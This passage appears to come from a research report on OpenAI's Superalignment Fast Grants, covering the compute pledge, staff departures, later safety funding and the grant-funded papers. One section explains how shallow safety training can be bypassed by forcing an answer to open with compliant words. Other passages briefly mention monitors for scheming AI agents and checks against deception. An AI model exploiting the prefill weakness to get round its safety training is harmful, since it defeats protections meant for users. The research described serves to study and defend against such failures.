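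It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the last year. In the last case, OpenAI could give the team very little compute until mid-2026 without breaking its promise.

The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team actually got around 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the company's oldest hardware, according to a summary by Tech Brew. That is less than half the promised rate if the pledge meant 5% a year, and at most a tenth if it meant 20% a year.

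OpenAI says the pledge still stands. In a 2024 letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, a group of US senators asked whether the company would honour the pledge and, if not, what share of its compute went to safety research. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered on 31 July that the company would continue to uphold it. Altman wrote the next day that the pledge covered "safety efforts across the entire company", as NDTV reported.

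The July 2023 announcement partly supports Altman, because OpenAI wrote there that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, a much narrower purpose than safety. Under Altman's wording, it could count the safety testing of an ordinary chatbot toward the pledge. Kwon's reply did not give the amount spent so far. The team clearly got much less than its members had expected, but outsiders can't judge the company-wide version of the pledge without figures from OpenAI, and the four-year period runs until mid-2027.

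### Who could still have run the grants

OpenAI named 18 contributors to the grants call, and at least six had left by the end of August 2024: Aschenbrenner, Izmailov, Sutskever, Leike, Burns and Saunders. Leike and Burns later worked at Anthropic. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund based on the ideas in his Situational Awareness essays, according to Fortune (2025). Saunders told the Senate that he resigned because he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI by itself.

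Many more people left than those named on the call. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, said that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Schulman, who had taken over the risk research in May, left for Anthropic in August, according to the newsletter Obsolete.

Aleksander Madry, Sherry Lachman, Chris Clark and Nat McAleese, who led the CriticGPT paper, also contributed to the call. None of the four is among the departures Goldman listed that August, but her list was incomplete and covered only people working on AGI safety, so it is weak evidence that they stayed. Kokotajlo also said some former members of the team had moved to groups where they could do similar work.

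OpenAI therefore probably still had people who could pay the grants, read the progress reports and answer technical questions. But nobody was clearly in charge of the programme. OpenAI does not seem to have announced who took it over, and a researcher who had just joined another team would have had little reason to make time for somebody else's grantees.

### What happened to the promises

There is no clear public record of how OpenAI ran the programme after May 2024. The promises differ in how much this silence reveals.

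The Slack workspace, office hours and quarterly emails were all private, so OpenAI could have kept them all without leaving a public record. The emails only required someone to receive them. The office hours depended much more on the team, because they were useful for talking to researchers who worked on the same problems, and several of the best-known researchers had left.

OpenAI had hoped to renew its one-year graduate fellowships. A fellowship that started in spring 2024 would have come up for renewal in spring 2025, about a year after the team closed. There is no known announcement of a renewal, though OpenAI could have extended individual fellowships privately.

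OpenAI hadn't promised a second round of grants, and no sign of one has turned up either. It would have had to advertise a second round to attract applicants, so the absence here is fairly good evidence that it never happened.

### New money in 2026

Some of OpenAI's outside funding continued. The company had helped set up the industry's AI Safety Fund in 2023, and the fund later gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. It is unclear how much of that money came from OpenAI. The fund's calls for proposals focused on biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents. One grantee, Apollo Research, was to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, which is close to what the Superalignment team meant by validation.

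In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a fund launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million. Its first backers included Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences, one of Eric Schmidt's philanthropies, so Schmidt and OpenAI were again funding the same research. Contributions from OpenAI and other new donors brought the total to £27 million, about a fifth of it from OpenAI.

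The selection was slower and more thorough than a four-week review could be. The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to its article *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board before choosing 60 projects. OpenAI said its gift did not influence the selection and only increased the number of vetted projects the fund could support.

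OpenAI also argued for funding work it did not control. Labs, it said, have the advantage in research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, but not in many other kinds of research. It said independent teams could test different assumptions and do work that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working. This was a real change from 2023, and it addresses much of the concern about a lab setting the agenda for its critics.

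Two of the later projects would not have fitted very well under the main headings of the 2023 call. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. It trains the checker to act as little as possible on its own, to reduce the risk of deception or hidden aims. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives, or what a system remembers and forgets, could keep AI under control.

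On 6 April, OpenAI (2026) announced a programme of its own, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship. It runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, less than five months, compared with a year for the Superalignment fellowship. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, compute and an OpenAI mentor, and can work at Constellation, a shared research space in Berkeley. OpenAI did not specify the stipend amount in its announcement. Fellows must produce a substantial piece of work, such as a paper or dataset, and have no access to OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI allowed itself up to 83 days after the deadline to notify successful applicants, about three times as long as in 2024.

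The largest potential source of money is the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit parent. Its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* in early 2026 that it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the next year on medical research, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience", which includes protecting children, biosecurity and AI model safety. Under model safety, the foundation plans to support independent testing, stronger industry standards and basic research on avoiding or detecting safety problems. Wojciech Zaremba, a cofounder of OpenAI, leads the resilience work. Taylor gave no separate sum for model safety, but 1% of the minimum budget would be $10 million, as much as the whole 2023 programme.

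| Programme | Money | Who chooses | 2023 topics that OpenAI or the foundation still named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superalignment Fast Grants, 2023 | $10 million, including Schmidt's share | OpenAI | Honesty, interpretability and superhuman systems |
| Alignment Project, 2026 | $7.5 million from OpenAI, £27 million in all | UK AI Security Institute | None of the three |
| Safety Fellowship, 2026 | Not announced | OpenAI | None of the three, but robustness and evaluation remain |
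| OpenAI Foundation, 2026 | No separate sum for model safety | The foundation | None of the three, but testing remains |

The last column covers only the funding announcements. OpenAI listed fields such as complexity theory, game theory and cryptography for the Alignment Project, and work in any of them could be relevant to superhuman systems. The fellowship's "agentic oversight" is related to scalable oversight. OpenAI did not intend the fellowship's list of priorities to be complete.

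OpenAI still works on the three topics but no longer makes them the priority in its invitations to outsiders. In his September 2026 essay, Pachocki wrote that an aligned AI should act honestly and that he expected machines meaningfully smarter than people within his lifetime. He also wanted monitors with direct access to a network's internals.

### A lapse or a fresh start

The main evidence that OpenAI's support for outside alignment research lapsed when the team ended is the gap of nearly two years between the date set for Fast Grants decisions and the gift to the Alignment Project. That is almost half the time the team had given itself to solve the problem. Apart from the industry fund, there is little sign that OpenAI gave new money to outside alignment research in that period.

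The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) takes a similar view, noting that OpenAI announced the fellowship hours after the New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved safety teams and dropped safety from the main activities listed in its tax filings. OpenAI had closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, the same month as the gift. The Next Web calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, although Arb Research found no named successor. On this account, OpenAI is using the fellowship to send safety questions to outsiders without rebuilding the teams that worked on them internally.

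The more favourable view is that the support resumed in a better form. At OpenAI's exchange rate, the Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million, more than three times the size of the Fast Grants, and a public body that sells no models decides who gets it. OpenAI's own contribution may also have grown, from about $5 million in 2023 to $7.5 million in 2026, if Schmidt provided half of the Fast Grants' $10 million, as the unsourced forum comment claimed.

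The favourable view is more convincing about independence than about scale. Most of the £27 million came from other donors, over half of it before OpenAI joined, and the company has made only one such gift. The critical view is right that the 2023 programme seems to have ended after one round. That programme was unusual in offering newcomers large grants to work on aligning superhuman systems, with help available from the researchers who had set the problems. None of its successors combines these features.

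## Who received the money and what they did with it

OpenAI does not seem to have published a list of grant recipients, but its nonprofit parent's tax records name some of them. Form 990, the annual US tax return for nonprofits, requires the parent to name every US organisation to which it gave more than $5,000. The return for 2024, signed on 17 November 2025, lists 14 payments described as a "Superalignment Research Grant".

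| Institution | Amount | Grantees discussed below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carnegie Mellon University | $950,000 | |
| University of California, Berkeley | $950,000 | |
| Stanford University | $524,000 | Rylan Schaeffer |
| Harvard University | $518,000 | |
| Princeton University | $420,000 | Sanjeev Arora, Xiangyu Qi, Ashwinee Panda |
| EleutherAI | $250,000 | Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose |
| Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC) | $230,000 | Zhiyuan Li |
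| University of Virginia | $200,000 | |
| University of Texas at Austin | $180,000 | |
| University of Michigan | $170,000 and $102,000 | |
| Cornell University | $150,000 | |
| University of Pennsylvania | $150,000 | |
| Washington University in St. Louis | $133,000 | |
| Total | $4,927,000 | |

The return does not list researchers or projects, so the names in the last column come from other sources, and matching them to amounts involves some guesswork. Kindora, a website that compiles grant data, dates the same payments to 2025, but the return covers calendar year 2024.

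The five largest sums went to Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley, Stanford, Harvard and Princeton, which together received 68% of the money. A large share of the original COVID-19 Fast Grants also went to leading universities. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that works on open models, is the only recipient that isn't a university or academic institute. The median payment was $215,000, and all were well below the $2 million maximum.

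### The other half of the $10 million

The payments come to slightly less than half of what OpenAI had offered. The 22 grants listed on the return, for subjects from AI safety to small-scale farming, add up to $7,610,333, the total the nonprofit reported for the year, so smaller unlisted grants don't account for the rest. The nonprofit also reported that it had not given more than $5,000 to individuals or to recipients abroad.

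The graduate fellowships should therefore be missing from the list, unless the nonprofit paid some of them through universities. It may have done so at Cornell and Pennsylvania, which each received $150,000, the value of one fellowship.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), by Hunter Lang and David Sontag of MIT and Aravindan Vijayaraghavan of Northwestern University, credits partial support from an OpenAI "Superalignment Fast" grant. Neither university is on the return's list, so at least one grant seems to have come from another source.

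OpenAI funded 50 of 2,700 applicants, according to TTIC's *Research Highlight*, a profile of the institute's professor Zhiyuan Li. If each payment in the return was one award, 36 awards are missing from it. If those were all $150,000 fellowships, they would have cost $5.4 million and brought the programme's total to $10.3 million, close to the advertised sum.

This suggests that OpenAI could well have spent the full amount, but the calculation assumes that all the missing awards were fellowships and that each payment corresponds to one award. The second assumption is doubtful. Michigan's two entries in the return fit this assumption, but Princeton has only one, although its researchers seem to have held at least two grants.

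The company itself is the most likely source of the missing money. Unlike a nonprofit, it doesn't have to publish a list of its payments, and it had hoped to give fellows their compute money directly. Schmidt's organisations could also have paid some grantees.

The nonprofit may also have planned to pay some of the missing $5 million in later instalments, since grants could run for up to two years. But it ended 2024 owing only $616,733 in total. If it uses accrual accounting, that figure includes any unconditional promises to pay grantees later, so such promises can't explain most of the missing money. The figure wouldn't include payments that depended on a grantee's progress or awards made in 2025.

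### A possible trace of Schmidt's gift

The 14 payments also equal 98% of the $5,023,159 in contributions that the nonprofit received in 2023. One simple explanation is that Schmidt gave the nonprofit about $5 million, which it passed on to universities and EleutherAI, while the company paid for everything else. This would fit the forum commenter's claim that at least half the funding came from Schmidt.

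The match could also be a coincidence. The nonprofit began 2024 with net assets of $21.1 million, or about $16 million without the previous year's contributions, so it could have paid for the grants from its savings. It received only $4,433 in contributions in 2024, so if Schmidt sent more money that year, it went somewhere else.

The return also lists $1 million to Meridian Prime for an "AI Safety Fund", probably the industry fund that OpenAI helped set up in 2023, and $333,333 to the Center for AI Safety. Together with the Superalignment grants, these make up 82% of what the nonprofit gave away in 2024.

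### A success rate below 2%

OpenAI made 50 awards from 2,700 applicants, a success rate of about 1.9%. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project later funded up to 7.5% of its applications. OpenAI also gave itself much less time to choose. To answer everyone within four weeks, it would have had to decide on about 96 applications a day, including weekends.

OpenAI may have missed its 17 March deadline for telling winners about their grants. TTIC dates Li's award to April 2024, at least two weeks after the deadline, though OpenAI could have told the winners before then. Even the end of April would have been only 72 days after applications closed, which is fast compared with most research funders.

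The programme was evidently popular, and with so many applicants, small differences in the reviewers' judgement must have affected many of the decisions. Well over 2,000 people or groups applied without receiving a grant, though the short application form spared them some work.

### EleutherAI and the price of a correct label

Mallen and Belrose (2024) credited Superalignment Fast Grants and two other funders in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They asked how to divide a fixed budget between unreliable labels and reliable ones from experts. In its weak-to-strong experiments, the Superalignment team had trained a large model entirely on a small model's unreliable labels, but a real developer could also pay experts for a few reliable ones.

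They were thinking of problems such as finding security holes in complicated software. Cheap labels for these problems would often be wrong, and having experts confirm that code has no subtle flaws could be extremely expensive.

The researchers used a model with half a billion parameters to produce the weak labels and Llama 3, with eight billion, as the strong model. They priced a correct label at $1 and a weak label at 10 cents, in an imaginary currency. They trained the strong model on the weak labels first and then on the correct ones, varying the mixture to see which gave the best results on yes-or-no questions about language and common sense.

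| Budget | Best share of weak labels | Accuracy | Accuracy with two examples in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $17 | All | 60% | 63% |
| $65 | All | 70% | 75% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% | 84% |
| $4,097 | None | 87% | 88% |

Buying only weak labels was best on a very small budget, because the model couldn't learn much from a handful of correct ones, but on a large budget weak labels were a waste of money. Between these extremes, a mixture was best. At $257, the best mixture was roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones, which split the money almost evenly. At $1,025, it was about 420 weak labels and 980 correct ones, so about 96% of the budget went to correct labels.

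Weak labels are useful at first because they are right often enough to improve the model. Once the model has learned most of what it can from them, additional money is better spent on correct labels.

The last column shows the effect of including two weakly labelled examples in the prompt during training. With the budget held at $65, this added five percentage points. It hardly mattered whether the prompt examples were labelled correctly, though the quality of the fine-tuning labels mattered a lot. Mallen and Belrose think the examples make the task more prominent to the model, so it takes less training to bring out the right ability.

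They also tried spending the money on correct labels for the questions the model was least certain about after its first round of training. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at $257 but made no difference at the other budgets. The method also requires stopping halfway through training to wait for the experts' labels.

### Stronger models needed fewer labels

The result most relevant to superalignment came from repeating the experiment with larger models on MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge. Even 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out the knowledge in the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, but the same number brought out most of the knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's commercial models, reached 92% accuracy with only ten examples.

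If this pattern continued, developers supervising a very capable model might do better to collect a few answers they could trust than thousands of doubtful ones. With fewer questions to answer, they could have several experts spend weeks on each. This would make weak-to-strong training less important wherever experts can eventually find the right answer.

Mallen and Belrose called their evidence on scale weak. OpenAI's fine-tuning service might include improvements of its own, and GPT-4o mini had received extra training that might make its knowledge of MMLU easier to draw out. The questions also had only two possible answers and resembled text that the models had seen in pretraining. The benchmarks weren't reliable enough to measure accuracy above 99%, which a safety check might need.

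A harder problem for superalignment is that correct labels, which could be bought here, may sometimes be unavailable at any price. Some judgements about superhuman work may be beyond every expert, which would leave the developer with only weak labels.

The project served two of OpenAI's priorities, scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization. Mallen and Belrose used an older definition of scalable oversight, as the problem of reducing the cost of good supervision. Under that definition, weak-to-strong generalization is one approach to scalable oversight.

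### A check on open models

EleutherAI also tested weak-to-strong generalization on open models. The group didn't name a funder in its blog post, so the connection with the grant is less certain. But Mallen and Belrose both worked on the project, and one of the models it used, Llama 3, wasn't released until April 2024, the month TTIC gives for Li's award.

The researchers used nearly the same pair of models to repeat OpenAI's experiment on 25 language datasets. On four, the models' scores were almost perfect, which left no gap to close. On all of the other 21, the student did better than its supervisor. This was useful because outsiders couldn't examine the models OpenAI had used.

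Improving on ordinary training proved much harder. EleutherAI suggests thinking of pretraining as giving the student prior beliefs. The supervisor produced the labels, so they are stronger evidence for its habits than for the truth, but pretraining leaves the student more inclined towards the truth. The researchers tried several ways to make the student rely more on that inclination.

In one experiment, the student relabelled its own training data, and a fresh copy of the model learned from the new labels. A copy that imitated its data perfectly would do no worse than the first student. The researchers repeated this once, but the students didn't consistently improve.

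In others, they trained simple probes on the strong model's internal activity to predict the weak labels. They used the probes' answers directly, trained the student on them, or threw out the examples where the probes and the labels disagreed most. These methods generally did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training, though the probes occasionally did better on individual datasets.

Only the confidence loss, the Superalignment team's most effective fix, showed signs of helping. It beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.135), probably because some of its shortfalls were larger than its typical gains. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's result, since OpenAI also found little benefit for models of the size EleutherAI used. OpenAI tested gaps in computing power of up to ten million times. EleutherAI's strong model had 16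 times as many parameters as its weak one, which by EleutherAI's rule of thumb means about 256 times as much computing power.

The researchers suggested that ordinary training might already bring out nearly everything the student knew about these tasks. Because the results varied so much, they also concluded that a method that works on one task may fail on the next, so somebody has to check whether a model has generalized as intended, using answers more reliable than the supervision it learned from. The study of label prices also suggests that such answers are useful, because a capable model seems able to make use of a small number of them.

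### Theories of why a student can beat its teacher

At least two grants went to theorists who studied when weak-to-strong generalization should happen. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan sought to explain how a student model can correct its teacher's mistakes and also answer questions on which the teacher gives no confident answer. In their explanation, a student learns to correct its teacher when it can't copy the mistakes without also getting similar examples wrong.

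A weak spam filter might identify junk mail only by the word "lottery". A stronger model trained on the filter's labels could also detect that these messages share a certain style of writing. To copy the filter exactly, the stronger model would have to treat two messages in the same style differently because one of them lacks the word. If that is harder to learn than a rule about style, the stronger model will catch junk mail that the filter misses.

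Other researchers built on this framework. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) noted that earlier theories had not identified which kinds of data produce the effect, and proposed that it depends on overlap density, the share of examples containing both a pattern the weak model can use and a harder one that only the strong model can learn. In the spam example, the overlapping examples are the messages with both the word and the style. Without them, the strong model would have no way to connect the two.

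In principle, a developer could act on this by looking for more examples of that kind. For superhuman work, though, people wouldn't understand the harder pattern and might not know which examples contained it.

The other award went jointly to Li and Sanjeev Arora, a professor at Princeton. TTIC says it was for further study of weak-to-strong generalization. With four others, they wrote a 2025 paper, *Weak-to-strong generalization even in random feature networks, provably*, which probably came out of the grant, given its subject and authors. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites it among earlier theoretical work.

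Random feature networks are simple models in which the first layer is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the last layer. They are not pretrained, so they have no hidden knowledge of subjects like chess or computer code. A proof that such a student can outperform its teacher therefore shows that the effect doesn't always require pretrained knowledge. The Superalignment team had explained its results by what large models learn in pretraining. That may still be the main reason with language models, but some of the improvement could come from more general properties of learning from noisy labels. If so, a student's success on an experiment is weaker evidence that it had the right answer before the experiment.

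### Safety training that stops after a few words

A grant to Xiangyu Qi and Ashwinee Panda supported work on a different priority, adversarial robustness. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) connects several known failures of safety training to shortcuts in that training. The main shortcut is that safety training may change how a model begins its answer but leave the rest mostly unchanged.

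A model can look safe this way because the first words of an answer largely determine what follows. An answer that opens with "I can't help with that" naturally continues as a refusal, but if a user can make it open with "Sure, here are the steps", a list of steps naturally follows, and the safety training may have done little to prevent it. Auditors of deliberately misaligned models have used the same weakness, forcing the first words of an answer to see what the model reveals.

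The paper argues that safety training should shape more of the answer than its opening, and offers early methods for doing this. It deals more with the misuse of 2024's models than with supervising a system smarter than its developers. It is still relevant to that problem, because a model that has only learned how to start a refusal would pass many tests of good behaviour. The researchers acknowledged that understanding such failures better could also help people jailbreak models, but thought open research on them was important for making future models safer.

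### Newcomers and the subjects they chose

OpenAI had wanted to attract people from outside alignment, and it seems to have partly succeeded. TTIC describes Li as a machine learning theorist interested in topics such as optimization and how training favours some solutions over others. Arora is also best known as a theorist. Lang and Sontag had earlier used language models to extract information from clinical records. All of them could apply what they already knew to weak-to-strong generalization, much as Burns had hoped.

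Mallen and Belrose had already worked on the experiments with models that gave false answers to Bob, which came out in the same month as OpenAI's call for applications.

At least six of the 13 institutions in OpenAI's return already had someone with money for alignment research. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, had recommended $15.7 million for alignment projects on deep learning, and the recipients included researchers at Princeton, Stanford, TTIC, Michigan, Cornell and Texas. They were mostly different people from the grantees named here, so OpenAI may still have brought in newcomers, but the overlap suggests that many of them worked in departments where somebody else had already started alignment research.

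None of these projects aimed to detect a model that was deceiving its trainers. EleutherAI's study of label prices is the most closely related to honesty, since it is about getting a model to report what it knows, but its models had no incentive to hide anything. Weak-to-strong generalization was the most common subject, even though OpenAI had dropped the prizes planned for it.

This is a small and uneven sample of the 50 awards. Stanford, Princeton, EleutherAI and TTIC together received only 29% of the payments in the return, and some of that money may have gone to researchers not named here. Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley together received more than those four. The remaining awards could easily include projects on deception.

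### What the grants can take credit for

An acknowledgment in a paper shows that a researcher had a grant, but it doesn't show that the grant produced the paper. For example, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) acknowledges an OpenAI Superalignment grant to co-author "RS", almost certainly Rylan Schaeffer of Stanford. But the paper is about governance, which OpenAI's call for technical alignment research didn't cover. Schaeffer probably held the grant for other work and mentioned it because it was paying for his time.

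The dates matter as well. OpenAI made Li's award in April 2024, and the other grantees presumably heard at about the same time.

| Work | Appeared | Priority it served | Connection with the grant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theory of how students correct teachers | May 2024 | Weak-to-strong generalization | Partial support, with several other funders |
| Shallow safety training | June 2024 | Adversarial robustness | Support for two researchers |
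| Problems in AI governance | July 2024 | None | Support for one author |
| Tests on open models | 2024 | Weak-to-strong generalization | Same group, but no funder named |
| Price of correct labels | October 2024 | Weak-to-strong generalization and scalable oversight | Support from three funders |
| Random feature networks | 2025 | Weak-to-strong generalization | Same subject and two of the same researchers |

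Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan published their theory about a month after the awards, so they must have done most of the work before any money could have arrived. The grant may have helped them finish it or continue with the subject, but it can't have been the reason they started. Much the same is true of the paper on shallow safety training, which came out a month later.

OpenAI's call for applications could have influenced work that began before the awards, because a researcher might have taken up weak-to-strong generalization in order to apply. Some of the roughly 2,650 unsuccessful applicants may have done the same and continued without OpenAI's money. If so, the programme influenced more research than it paid for, but its influence would be very hard to separate from that of the team's own paper on the subject, which came out in the same week as the call.

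The strongest evidence that the grants made a difference is EleutherAI's work on label prices, which appeared six months after the awards and was close to what OpenAI had asked for. But EleutherAI also had support from Open Philanthropy and the cloud computing company CoreWeave. Only the grantees could say whether their work would have happened without OpenAI's money. The founders of the original Fast Grants asked their recipients that question, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published anything similar.
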